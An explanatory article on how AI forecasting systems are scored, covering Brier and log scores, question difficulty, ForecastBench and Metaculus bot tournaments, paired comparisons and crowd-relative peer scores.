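# Difficulty-adjusted and crowd-relative scoring of AI forecasters

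## Why a raw Brier score mixes skill with question difficulty

To answer a forecasting question, a forecaster gives a probability, from 0 to 100%, that an event will happen by some date. Researchers now put such questions to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Forecasts help people plan, and a question about next month has the added advantage that its answer cannot be in an existing model's training data. An AI forecaster may be just a model with a prompt, or a larger program that searches the news, queries several models and takes the median of their answers.

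A good raw Brier score can come from a skilled forecaster or from easy questions, because some events are nearly certain and others are close to a coin toss. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that a perfect record on whether the sun will rise tomorrow is unimpressive. Difficulty-adjusted and crowd-relative scores are meant to remove the effect of question difficulty so that what remains reflects the forecaster's skill.

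### The Brier score, the log score and propriety

The Brier score is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so 0.25 is the usual baseline for an uninformed forecaster.

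The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Higher is better, and the maximum is 0. The same 80% forecast scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 if the event happens and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it does not. The Brier and log scores differ most for confident mistakes. A forecaster who says 99% and is wrong gets a Brier score of 0.98, close to the worst value of 1. The same mistake gets a log score of −4.6, and a failed forecast of 100% gets minus infinity.

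Both are strictly proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets its best expected score only by reporting its true belief. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) states that the expected Brier score is lowest if and only if the predictions equal the true probabilities. A forecaster who believes that an event has a 70% chance expects a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 if it reports 70%, 0.22 if it reports 80%, and 0.30 if it reports 100%.

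Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. One such rule scores a forecast by the probability it placed on the actual outcome, with higher being better. Under this rule, a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely scores 0.58 on average by reporting 70% and 0.70 by reporting 100%, so the forecaster does best by exaggerating. Plain accuracy, the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, has a related defect because it counts 51% and 99% the same. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, accept accuracy as a sanity check on yes/no questions but never as the main measure.

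A proper scoring rule gives forecasters an incentive to report their true beliefs on each question, but it doesn't make scores on different sets of questions comparable.

### How much of the score comes from the question

A little algebra shows why. Let an event have true probability p and let the forecaster say q. The expected Brier score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which rearranges to

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

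The forecaster controls only (q − p)², the squared difference between its forecast q and the event's true probability p. The other term in the expected score, p(1 − p), is the same whatever the forecast.

Suppose a forecaster knows the base rate b of each kind of event, meaning how often events of that kind occur, and always gives b as its forecast. Its own error is zero, and its expected Brier score is b(1 − b). That is 0.25 for events with a 50% base rate and 0.0475 for events with a 5% base rate, so the same forecaster scores about five times worse on the first group. A bad forecaster on easy questions can also beat a good one on hard questions. Someone who gives a 25% forecast for events with a 5% chance overestimates by a factor of five, but their expected score is 0.0475 + (0.25 − 0.05)² = 0.0875, about a third of the first forecaster's score on the 50% events.

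The distortion also occurs within a single set of questions. Paleka and colleagues imagine a benchmark of 100 questions, 50 of them coin tosses and 50 rare events with a 5% base rate. One forecaster predicts the rare events perfectly but knows only the base rate for the coin tosses, so its average score is (0 + 0.25)/2 = 0.125. Another knows only the base rate for the rare events but has enough insight into the coin tosses to lower its score on them from 0.25 to 0.15. Its average is (0.0475 + 0.15)/2, or about 0.10, which is clearly better than the first forecaster's.

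To score 0.15 on events that happen half the time, a forecaster must correctly sort them into groups with about an 82% and an 18% chance of happening. That takes real skill, though it is far from perfect forecasting. Sorting these events into 72% and 28% groups is enough to improve the score as much as foreseeing every rare event would. This is a drawback of using the Brier score as a headline number for anyone who cares about rare events such as pandemics, wars and bank failures.

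Even when the Brier score ranks two forecasters correctly on rare events, their scores may differ very little. Paleka and colleagues describe a conclave of 100 cardinals, with one question for each on whether he will become Pope. A forecaster who gives everybody 1% has a Brier score of 0.0099. A better informed one gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual Pope, and 0.5% to each of the rest, and scores 0.0085. The difference of about 0.0014 would be too small to notice in any average that also included a few coin tosses. The log score separates the two more clearly, at −0.056 for the first and −0.032 for the second. Paleka and colleagues built the example to show a flaw in judging forecasters by calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The forecaster who gives everybody 1% is perfectly calibrated, while the better informed one looks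 worse.

Switching to the log score reduces the difficulty problem but doesn't remove it. A forecaster who states the correct base rate has an expected log score of −0.69 on a coin toss and −0.20 on an event with a 5% chance. The ratio between the two is about 3.5, compared with more than 5 under the Brier score.

This arithmetic can't be applied directly to real questions, because nobody observes p. A question such as whether a company will file for a stock market listing by March has only one outcome, and the probability a sensible person would give it depends on what that person knows. Question difficulty therefore has to be defined by how badly a stated reference or population of forecasters does, or is expected to do, on the question. Even without an exact measure, the effect of difficulty is large enough to outweigh differences between systems. FutureSearch, which builds and tests AI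 forecasters, warns on its blog that a confidence interval around one system's Brier score is more informative about how hard the question set is than about the system.

### ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments

Two running evaluations supply most of the public evidence on AI forecasters, and they handle difficulty in different ways.

ForecastBench is a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute. It began in 2024 with sets of 1,000 questions. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes its present form, in which each fortnightly round has 500 yes/no questions. Half are market questions, such as "Will a human step foot on Mars by 2030?", taken from the forecasting platforms Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The other half are dataset questions, which a program generates from templates,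 using data series on armed conflict, economics, share prices and Wikipedia pages. One of these asked whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a particular world record a month later. The overall score is the simple average of the scores on market and dataset questions.

ForecastBench samples its questions ten days before forecasts are due, and entrants then get 24 hours with the published set, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*. Of its two leaderboards, Baseline is for models working without tools or market prices, while Tournament allows any method. In the organisers' own Tournament runs, the prompt includes each market question's price. That price is typically about ten days old, so it can differ from the price on the day forecasts are due (the due-date price).

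The human baseline on ForecastBench comes from superforecasters, people with a strong record in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments. In July 2024, 39 of them spent nine days forecasting 200 questions (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *ForecastBench*). Each question got at least three forecasts and about eight on average, and the leaderboard shows the panel's median. Every later model has been compared with that one panel, which creates a separate problem. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute said in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it planned a new superforecaster round for the autumn.

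Since March 2026 ForecastBench has published its results on a scale called the Brier Index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score).

On the Index, always answering 50% scores 50, perfect foresight scores 100, and a Brier score of 0.09 becomes 70. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds first claimed in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that the Index was strictly proper, but withdrew the claim after readers objected. On a single question, the square root turns the squared error into an absolute error, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by answering 0% or 100%. Over many independent questions, this incentive to exaggerate nearly disappears. Because ForecastBench takes the square root only after averaging, the Index ranks forecasters in the same order as the underlying Brier score. For the same reason, any effect of question difficulty on that Brier score remains in the Index.

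Metaculus, a forecasting website, has run tournaments for AI forecasters ("bots") since 2024, now under the name FutureEval. The spring 2026 season had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, 56% of them yes/no and the rest numeric or multiple choice. A new question opened every two hours and stayed open for 90 minutes. Ten Pro forecasters, whom Metaculus picks for their record on the site and their clear explanations of their reasoning, answered 99 of the same questions. They had three days for each, and the organisers hid their forecasts so that bots couldn't copy them.

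To compare bots with the Pros, Metaculus forms a team from the ten bots that did best on the other 198 questions. It combines each team's forecasts, using the median for yes/no questions, and multiplies the difference between the teams' log scores by 100. The Pros led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 points per question in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the lead had fallen to 0.26 points by summer. Neither the spring nor the summer 2026 lead was statistically significant.

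Metaculus questions also show how the base rate affects a raw score. Two thirds of the yes/no questions in the spring season resolved No. A program that answered 33% to all of them, without reading any, would have had a Brier score of about 0.22, instead of the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%.

### Why AI forecasters seldom answer the same questions

If every forecaster answered every question, a raw average would rank them fairly on that set. The first version of ForecastBench relied on this and used plain Brier scores. That approach could not last because of how AI systems are released and how questions resolve.

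New models appear every few months, and by then the questions put to the last model have often resolved. A new model may have learned the answers to those questions in training. Researchers do sometimes test models on past questions while trying to restrict them to what was known at the time, but Paleka and colleagues describe several ways that later information leaks in. Date filters on search engines let through pages that were edited later. The choice of questions can also reveal an answer. For example, a model that knows it is being tested in 2025 on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100 can infer that the answer is no, because a yes could not have been confirmed before 2026. Using questions that have not yet resolved avoids these leaks, but then each generation of models answers different questions. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, shares no questions with the superforecasters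 of July 2024.

Entrants also skip questions, sometimes by choice and sometimes because a service goes down or a model returns a badly formatted answer. Two bots in the spring 2026 tournament answered only 51 and 137 of the 297 questions, and their average scores would have put them in the top five. Metaculus ranks by the sum of scores rather than the average, partly because such bots may have been lucky. Skipped questions would distort raw Brier scores even more. In the mixed benchmark of coin tosses and rare events, a forecaster who knows only the base rates scores about 0.149 on all 100 questions. If it skipped the coin tosses, it would score 0.0475 and appear much more skilled. The original ForecastBench filled gaps with the crowd's forecast on market questions and with 50% on dataset questions. This keeps the question set the same for everyone but credits an entrant with forecasts it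 never made.

Difficulty also depends on the forecast horizon. The original dataset questions asked for forecasts at eight horizons, from seven days to ten years, and the first published results could cover only those up to 180 days. A leaderboard averages over the questions that have resolved so far, which for a recent entrant are mostly short-horizon ones. Whether this improves the entrant's score depends on the question. The world record was very likely to stand for another month and less certain to stand for ten years, so the shorter horizon was easier to forecast. But a short horizon doesn't make every question easy, since whether a share price will be higher in a week is close to a coin toss.

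In the early ForecastBench results, comparing Brier scores from different question sets would have reversed the ranking of OpenAI's GPT-4o and the superforecasters. Karger and colleagues scored GPT-4o, with the crowd's forecast in its prompt, on the questions that the human panel answered and again on the full set for models. On market questions, its Brier score was 0.113 on the human set and 0.069 on the full set. The superforecasters' median scored 0.074 on the human set. GPT-4o's 0.069 looks slightly better than that, but on the shared questions the model was well behind. Two things unrelated to GPT-4o's forecasting skill contributed to the gap between its scores: the human set had only 76 market forecasts, so some of the gap is chance, and half of the full set consisted of questions about pairs of events.

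Smaller changes in question difficulty can also distort comparisons. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues put superforecasters at 0.081 and the best LLM at 0.101 on their adjusted scale, and estimated that the best models were improving by about 0.016 a year. If one in ten questions changes from an event with a 5% chance to one with a 50% chance, the raw score of a forecaster who states correct base rates gets worse by 0.020. That equals the gap between the best LLM and the superforecasters, and is more than a year of progress.

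Three existing or proposed remedies judge a forecaster's error relative to the kind of question asked. Metaculus compares a forecaster with the other forecasters on the same question. Paleka and colleagues propose measuring a system's edge over the human crowd, which on a prediction market means comparing it with the market price. ForecastBench subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the forecaster's score. For market questions, the estimate comes from the market's Brier score, and for dataset questions, it comes from a statistical model of all the forecasters' scores.

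## How subtracting a reference forecast reduces variance

Subtracting a reference forecast's score corrects for question difficulty and removes much of the chance variation in a forecaster's average score. Removing this variation matters even when two forecasters answer the same questions, because the gaps between good forecasters are small and a few surprising outcomes can hide them.

### Two sources of noise

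A forecaster's average score depends on luck, both in whether the organisers drew easier or harder questions and in how each event turned out.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes the statistics of language model tests in general. He treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger population, and splits each score into the average score the model would get on that question and a random remainder. The variance of the scores is the sum of the variances of these two parts. In the tests Miller considers, the remainder comes from the model, which may answer the same question differently each time. Asking each question ten times and averaging the scores cuts the remainder's variance to a tenth.

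Some of the randomness in a forecaster's score comes from how the event turns out, and repeating the question can't reduce it because each event has only one outcome. But the same outcome affects the score of everyone who answered the question, so subtracting one forecaster's score from another's can cancel much of this randomness.

### The variance of a Brier difference

Let an event have true probability p, let the forecaster say f and let the reference forecast be m. Write X for the outcome, 1 or 0. Because X² = X, the forecaster's Brier score is

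(f − X)² = f² + (1 − 2f)X.

Only X is random, and its variance is p(1 − p), so the outcome variance of the raw score is (1 − 2f)²p(1 − p). Writing the reference's score in the same way and subtracting it gives

(f − X)² − (m − X)² = f² − m² − 2(f − m)X.

The average of X is p, so the difference has

mean (f − p)² − (m − p)² and outcome variance 4(f − m)²p(1 − p).

Subtracting the reference forecast's score removes from the mean the irreducible term p(1 − p), which made raw scores on different questions hard to compare. The variance of the difference depends on how far the forecaster is from the reference. If the two agree closely, a surprising outcome worsens both scores by almost the same amount, so the difference barely changes.

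Suppose that p is 0.10, the forecaster correctly says 0.10 and the reference says 0.15.

| | Forecaster | Reference | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score if the event happens | 0.8100 | 0.7225 | +0.0875 |
| Score if it doesn't | 0.0100 | 0.0225 | −0.0125 |
| Average score | 0.0900 | 0.0925 | −0.0025 |
| Standard deviation | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

The forecaster's edge of 0.0025 is about 1% of the raw score's standard deviation (0.24), but about 8% of the standard deviation of the score difference from the reference (0.03). Over n questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.03/√n. The edge equals two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously, when n = (2 × 0.03/0.0025)² = 576.

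If the forecaster and the reference answered separate sets of questions, their outcome variances would add up instead of cancelling. The variance of the difference would be 0.24² + 0.21² = 0.102 per question, and reaching the same threshold would require about 65,000 questions for each, even if every question had the same 10% chance. Any variation in difficulty between the two sets would increase that number.

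With 576 shared questions, the expected edge is exactly two standard errors, so the observed edge would fall below that threshold about half the time. An 80% chance of a statistically significant result would require about 1,130 shared questions.

### When subtraction adds noise

Subtracting a reference forecast's score can increase outcome noise instead of reducing it. If an event has a 50% chance and the forecaster says 50%, the forecaster's raw Brier score is 0.25 whatever happens. A reference forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. Subtracting the reference's score turns a score with no outcome noise into one with a standard deviation of 0.1.

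*A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2021) uses the same case to show how a less accurate forecaster can win by luck. Over 100 questions whose true probabilities are all 50%, a perfect forecaster's squared errors always sum to 25. A contestant who says 40% or 60% at random on each question has an expected total of 26, with a standard deviation of about 1. All the luck comes from this contestant's forecasts, which have roughly a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster's.

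Subtracting the Brier score of a reference forecast m reduces outcome noise only if m is closer to the forecast than 50% is. This is because a 50% forecast always scores 0.25, so a raw Brier score is already a comparison with 50%, apart from that constant. A competent reference is usually closer than 50% on rare events, but often isn't on questions that the forecaster considers nearly even.

Subtraction can still greatly reduce variance across a mixed set of questions. In the earlier benchmark, half the questions are coin tosses and half are events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who knows these probabilities has raw scores with a standard deviation of about 0.17. Roughly a third of the variance comes from the mix of questions and the rest from outcomes. Subtracting the scores of a reference that forecasts 60% for the coin tosses and 10% for the rare events lowers the standard deviation to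 about 0.07, even though it adds noise to the score on every coin toss.

### Correlation and paired comparison

When forecasts and probabilities vary from question to question, the benefit of sharing questions depends on the correlation ρ between the two forecasters' scores. If their scores have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the variance of the difference on one question is

σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂.

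The correlation ρ between two forecasters' scores is zero when they answer separate sets of questions. When they answer the same questions and their scores have equal standard deviations, the variance of the difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ), so with a correlation of 0.9 the same precision takes a tenth as many questions as it would with separate sets. In the worked example, every question was identical and both forecasts were below 50%, so the correlation was exactly 1 and the standard deviation of the difference was 0.24 − 0.21 = 0.03. If one forecast had been below 50% and the other above, the correlation would have been −1, because every outcome that helped one forecaster would have hurt the other, and sharing questions would have increased the noise.

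Statisticians call this a paired comparison. An analyst takes the difference between the two scores on each question, then divides the standard deviation of those differences by √n to get the standard error of the mean difference. This doesn't require an estimate of p. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends pairing in general because it makes a test more sensitive without requiring more data.

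Miller also recommends pairing two models' scores by question. He assumes that the random parts of the two scores are uncorrelated, so pairing helps only to the extent that the same questions are hard for both models. In forecasting, however, both scores also depend on the same outcome, which usually raises their correlation. The standard error calculated from question-by-question differences includes this effect automatically.

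His numerical example also understates the benefit. For two models with equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, he reports that pairing cuts the variance by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9. His formula actually gives 1/12, a cut of half. With this correction, detecting a difference of 0.03 requires about 730 questions rather than the 969 he reports.

### The best weight on the reference

So far the reference's score has been subtracted in full. If the aim is to estimate a forecaster's own average score as precisely as possible, a different weight may work better. The reference then serves as a control variate, a quantity that varies along with the one of interest and whose long-run average is known. When the reference does unusually badly on a sample of questions, the sample was probably hard or surprising, and the analyst corrects the forecaster's score for part of that bad luck:

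adjusted score = forecaster's score − w × (reference's score − reference's long-run average).

The adjusted score is the forecaster's score minus w times the reference's score. If these two scores have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, the variance of the adjusted score is σ₁² + w²σ₂² − 2wρσ₁σ₂. This variance is lowest when w = ρσ₁/σ₂, where it equals σ₁²(1 − ρ²).

Suppose the two standard deviations are equal. At a correlation of 0.6, full subtraction lowers the variance of the forecaster's score by 20%, and a weight of 0.6 lowers it by 36%. At a correlation of 0.4, full subtraction raises the variance by 20%, but a weight of 0.4 still lowers it by 16%. A loosely related reference should therefore get a small weight. When the standard deviations differ, the best weight can exceed 1. In the worked example it is 0.24/0.21, or about 1.14, and it removes all the outcome noise.

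This precision has two drawbacks. First, the analyst has to know the reference's long-run average, or estimate it from a much larger pool of questions than the forecaster answered. The sample's own average won't work, because the correction would then be zero. Second, a weight below 1 only partly adjusts for difficulty when forecasters face different questions. The expected value of the forecaster's score minus w times the reference's score contains (1 − w)p(1 − p), so a weight of 0.6 leaves 40% of the irreducible difficulty in the result. Only a weight of 1 removes it all, which is a good reason for a leaderboard with changing questions to accept some extra variance.

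A test of whether the forecaster beats the reference must use a weight of 1, because the quantity of interest is the difference between their scores.

### How much of the variation comes from the questions

In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), Kevin Murphy, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, measured how much the questions affect scores on a real benchmark. He built a forecasting program called BLF, which searches the web in steps and keeps a running probability and a written summary of the evidence. He ran twelve configurations from his experiments five times on each of 400 questions from two ForecastBench rounds in late 2025. A few runs failed, leaving 23,853 scores.

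Murphy then split the variation with a standard technique, two-way analysis of variance. The underlying model is

score = overall average + method effect + question effect + residual.

The question effect accounted for 62.2% of the variance and the choice of method for 2.7%. The other 35.1% was residual, which includes both differences between repeated runs of the same method and the tendency of some methods to do better on particular questions.

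Murphy describes the 62% as question difficulty, but it also includes luck. All twelve methods were scored on the same outcomes, so if an event with a real 10% chance happened, every sensible method scored badly and the question looked hard. The distinction doesn't matter when comparing methods, because subtraction removes both. The percentages also depend on which methods he included. Twelve configurations by one researcher are probably more alike than systems from rival companies, which would make the share due to method smaller than it would be among those systems. Murphy analysed the Brier Index, which depends on the absolute error for a single forecast, so the split for Brier scores would be somewhat different.

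Under this model, if each method answers once, their scores on the same question have a correlation of 62.2/(62.2 + 35.1), or about 0.64. Pairing would therefore reduce the variance of the difference between them by about 64%. This is useful, but much smaller than the more than hundredfold reduction in the worked example, where every question was identical and the forecasts were always five points apart. Averaging five runs would raise the correlation further, to about 0.90 if the whole residual came from differences between runs.

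To compare BLF with rival systems, Murphy used a paired bootstrap. He sampled with repeats from the events that both systems had forecast, until the new sample was as large as the original. He kept the two forecasts for each event together. He then recalculated each system's Brier Index on the new sample, took the difference and repeated the process 5,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences form the confidence interval. A bootstrap suits the Brier Index because the difference between two systems isn't a simple average of differences on single events.

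BLF's overall Brier Index was 73.3 (95% interval 71 to 76), and a system from the company Cassi scored 70.8 (69 to 73). Although the intervals overlap, BLF's lead of 2.4 points on paired events was statistically significant at the 5% level.

Pairing also corrected for missing rounds. xAI's Grok 4.20 had entered only the October round, where it scored 70.5 and BLF scored 71.9. Pairing therefore reduced its gap to BLF from 2.8 points to 1.4, a difference that could easily have been chance. Foresight-32B, from Lightning Rod Labs, had entered only the November round, where BLF scored 74.9, so pairing increased its gap from 4.0 points to 5.6.

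These comparisons have limits that pairing can't remove. Murphy ran BLF on past questions, with filters to keep out later information, while its rivals had submitted their forecasts to the live benchmark. He also calls the tests exploratory and didn't adjust them for the number of comparisons he made.

### How many questions a comparison needs

Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) calculated it for a benchmark where AI agents forecast Polymarket questions and a blockchain records their answers. Their Alpha Score is the market's Brier score minus the agent's, so it is positive when the agent did better. They derive the same outcome variance as above, four times the squared disagreement times p(1 − p).

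By one estimate, an agent needs about 350 resolved forecasts for an 80% chance of detecting a true edge of 0.02 at the 5% level, 1,392 for an edge of 0.01, and 5,567 for an edge of 0.005. Halving the edge quadruples the number needed. These figures are for a one-sided test, which can only detect agents that are better than the market. A two-sided test would require about 440 forecasts for an edge of 0.02.

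These figures assume that every event has a 50% chance and that the agent always disagrees with the market by 15 points. On events with a 10% chance, the same disagreement would produce only 36% as much variance, and detecting an edge of 0.02 would take about 125 forecasts. Holding the disagreement fixed can also overstate the number of forecasts needed to detect a small edge. An agent that always knows the true probability has a small edge only when the market is nearly right, and the variance is then lower because the two disagree less. On events with a 50% chance, such an agent would need about 620 forecasts to show an edge of 0.01, less than half the published figure. However, the calculation ignores variation in the agent's edge from one question to another, which would increase the number needed.

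*Foresight Arena* also contains a leaderboard based on 350 simulated forecasts per agent. The introduction describes a live evaluation, but according to the results section, the model names are placeholders. In the simulation, the top agent had a Brier score of 0.1945 with a standard error of 0.0099, and an edge over the market of 0.0049 with a standard error of 0.0036. Comparing the agent with the market reduced the standard error by nearly two thirds, but the edge was still too small to be statistically significant.

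Other simulations give similar results. In Aldous's model tournament of 100 questions, a forecaster who is typically 10 percentage points away from the true probability beats one who is typically 15 points away only 78% of the time. With 300 contestants whose typical errors range from 0 to 30 points, the winner is most likely to be around the 100th most accurate. The best contestants give nearly the same forecasts and so get nearly the same score, while some of the many less accurate ones get lucky and score higher. Aldous assumes that contestants make independent errors, but acknowledges that real forecasters who read the same evidence would tend to err in the same direction.

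*comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*, a simulation by a Metaculus employee, used paired tests on log scores to compare a perfect forecaster with others whose forecasts contained random errors. Even with 100 independent questions, a fairly large difference in skill was statistically significant less than half the time. With 50 questions, a forecaster who was off by 6.5 percentage points on average beat the perfect one in about 24% of simulated tournaments.

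### Why the effective sample is smaller than the count

All these calculations treat questions as independent, but many aren't. Murphy's 400 questions included only 355 distinct ones, because some appeared in both rounds. They produced 791 scored events, because most dataset questions resolved at several horizons. If a share price jumps in the first week, it will probably still be above its starting value after a month. A forecaster who predicted a rise at both horizons then gets credit twice for largely the same movement.

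If questions come in groups of k, and the score differences within a group have correlation r, the effective sample size is roughly

n / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Murphy's 200 dataset questions gave 591 events, about three per question. These would be equivalent to about 300 independent events if the correlation within each question were 0.5, and to 200 if it were 1. Murphy points out that his bootstrap for comparing BLF with its rivals resampled events individually and so ignored this dependence. Accounting for it would probably widen the intervals, and BLF's overall lead over Cassi might no longer be significant.

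One solution is to resample whole groups. Murphy did this when he tested BLF with and without its evidence summary, keeping all the horizons of a question together. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, has a similar bootstrap for grouped questions. Miller gives a formula for clustered standard errors, which account for the correlations within each group. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one, so the test was as informative as one with about a ninth as many independent questions.

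Correlation between questions affects a paired comparison only if it remains in the score differences, which can be uncorrelated even when the raw scores are correlated. If an unexpected war makes both forecasters wrong by the same amount on 20 questions, the error cancels in every difference. If only one of them had predicted peace, the war shifts all 20 differences in the same direction, so they are correlated.

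Political questions can depend on each other in this way without sharing any wording. Paleka and colleagues cite forecasts made in September 2024 about American policy in 2025, many of which depended on who won the presidential election. An honest forecaster would average over both possible winners, while one who assumed a winner would do either very well or very badly on all those questions together.

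Suppose 50 questions all resolve Yes if one candidate wins and No if the other does, and each candidate has an even chance. A forecaster who says 50% on every question scores 0.25. One who says 90% on every question has a worse expected score, 0.41, but half the time scores 0.01 and beats the first forecaster. If the 50 questions were independent coin tosses, the overconfident forecaster would win about 0.1% of the time.

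Adding more questions about the same election wouldn't fix this. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, moving both the forecast dates and the outcome dates, so that any one election's result is unknown in only one test.

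## Scoring a forecaster against other forecasters

In a tournament, the other contestants can serve as the reference. Everyone who answered a question faced the same difficulty and the same outcome, so their average score shows how hard the question turned out to be. Organisers and researchers have built several scores that subtract a reference score based on the contestants' results. One also divides by the spread of the contestants' scores, which changes the incentives.

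### The standardised Brier score

The Good Judgment Project, which first identified superforecasters, ran forecasting tournaments for people in seasons of about nine months, each with more than 100 questions. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, describe the score that researchers apply to its data. They calculate a person's Brier score on a question for each day, average over the days, and then compare the result with other people's:

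standardised Brier score = (forecaster's Brier score − average Brier score on the question) / standard deviation of the Brier scores on the question.

A forecaster's overall result is the average over the questions it answered. Zero is average, and lower is better.

Suppose three forecasters give 80%, 60% and 40% to an event that happens. Their Brier scores are 0.04, 0.16 and 0.36, with an average of 0.187 and a standard deviation of 0.132. Their standardised scores are therefore −1.11, −0.20 and +1.31.

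*Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) used this score to sort users of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, into more and less skilled groups. Users of the site pick their own questions, so their raw Brier scores wouldn't have been comparable.

Dividing by the standard deviation stops a few questions with widely spread scores from dominating the average, but it also magnifies tiny disagreements. If three forecasters forecast 2%, 3% and 4% and the event doesn't happen, their standardised scores are −1.15, −0.14 and +1.29, almost the same as in the first example. A gap of two percentage points on one question counts for about as much as a gap of 40 on another. Atanasov and Himmelstein also list a "delta Brier score", which is the difference between a forecaster's Brier score and that of the consensus forecast, without the division.

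### Metaculus' baseline and peer scores

Metaculus builds its scores on the log score because, as Metaculus explains in an essay on its scoring system, the log score is more sensitive to forecasts below 10% or above 90%. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the formulas. For a yes/no question, with P the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome,

baseline score = 100 × (ln P − ln 0.5) / ln 2.

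A forecast of 50% scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 100. For a multiple-choice question with N options, 1/N replaces 0.5 and ln N replaces ln 2.

The baseline score is a rescaled log score that compares a forecaster with a uniform guess, so it does not adjust for how predictable the question is. A forecaster who knows the true probability averages 0 on coin tosses and +71 on events with a 5% chance.

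The peer score replaces the uniform guess with the other contestants. It is the average difference between a forecaster's log score and each of the others', multiplied by 100:

peer score = 100 × (ln P − average of ln Pᵢ over the other forecasters).

The peer scores of all contestants on any question add up to zero. An older Metaculus score instead compared each forecaster with the median forecast. The median is hard to beat, so most people had negative scores, and Metaculus reports that many found this demoralising.

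The three forecasters in the earlier example have log scores of −0.22, −0.51 and −0.92. The first one's peer score is 100 × (−0.22 + 0.71), or about +49. The table shows all three peer scores and how they change when a fourth forecaster joins.

| Forecast for an event that happens | Three forecasters | Fourth says 80% | Fourth says 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | +49 | +33 | +102 |
| 60% | +6 | −6 | +64 |
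| 40% | −55 | −60 | +10 |
| Fourth forecaster | – | +33 | −175 |

Adding a copy of the best forecaster lowers the original's score from +49 to +33, although nobody has changed a forecast. The 60% forecaster falls from above average to below average. If the added forecaster is badly wrong instead, even the 40% forecaster gets a positive score.

The order of the original three stays the same in every column, because a new entrant changes the average but not who was closer to the truth. Peer scores are harder to compare when contestants answer different questions, because each contestant is then scored against a different group. A mediocre bot can get good peer scores on questions that mostly weak bots answered. In Metaculus tournaments, a skipped question counts as 0, so a bot that skips a question gets the score of an average contestant on that question.

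Peer scores also can't show whether a whole field is improving, because the average is always zero. One of Metaculus' own bots, built on GPT-4o with nearly the same simple prompt each season, came 4th of 55 in the third quarter of 2024. Metaculus reports that it then came 17th of 44, 44th of 45 and, in the second quarter of 2025, 82nd of 96. If the bot's skill stayed constant, its fall in the rankings shows that its competitors got better. This inference is fairly weak, because OpenAI updated the model, Metaculus changed the bot's news source, and the ranking of a similar bot built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed more erratically.

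Peer scores from different tournaments therefore can't be compared directly. On the main Metaculus site, the combined forecast of all users has an average peer score of 14.8, according to Metaculus, and has ranked among the site's top ten in every two-year period since 2016. The ten highest-ranked bots in spring 2026 averaged between 13.2 and 18.9, but they were scored against other bots.

Averages of peer scores are also vulnerable to luck. When Metaculus first tried ranking its users this way, the leaders had each answered fewer than five questions. When it required at least 30 questions, the leaders had answered just over 30. Metaculus settled on adding imaginary questions with a score of 0 until everyone had at least 40, which pulls the scores of users with short records towards the average.

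### Incentives to report true beliefs

The log score is proper, and subtracting the other forecasters' average score keeps it proper. A forecaster's expected peer score is its expected log score minus the expected average of the others. If the forecaster can't influence that average, it maximises its expected peer score by maximising its expected log score, which it does by reporting its true belief. The same reasoning applies to any score that subtracts a reference, including the Brier differences in the previous section.

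A contestant can influence the average of the others' forecasts if the other contestants see and copy its forecasts, or if it controls a second entry. In the last column of the table, the 80% forecaster could have doubled its score by submitting the 10% forecast under another name. This would help it less in the rankings, because its rivals' scores would also rise.

Division can break propriety. A skill score, common in weather forecasting, divides the forecaster's error by the reference's:

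skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / reference's Brier score).

Suppose the reference forecast is 20% and the forecaster believes 30%. The skill score divides the forecaster's Brier score by the reference's, which is 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't, so the forecaster's squared error counts 16 times as much when the event doesn't happen. Given the forecaster's belief, an honest forecast of 30% has an expected skill score of −0.80, while a forecast of 3% has one of +0.54. The forecaster can therefore improve its expected score by forecasting well below the reference, even though it believes the reference is too low.

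The distortion nearly disappears if the analyst averages each Brier score over many questions before dividing, because a single outcome then hardly affects the denominator. Dividing by a number fixed in advance, such as the ln 2 in the baseline score, causes no distortion.

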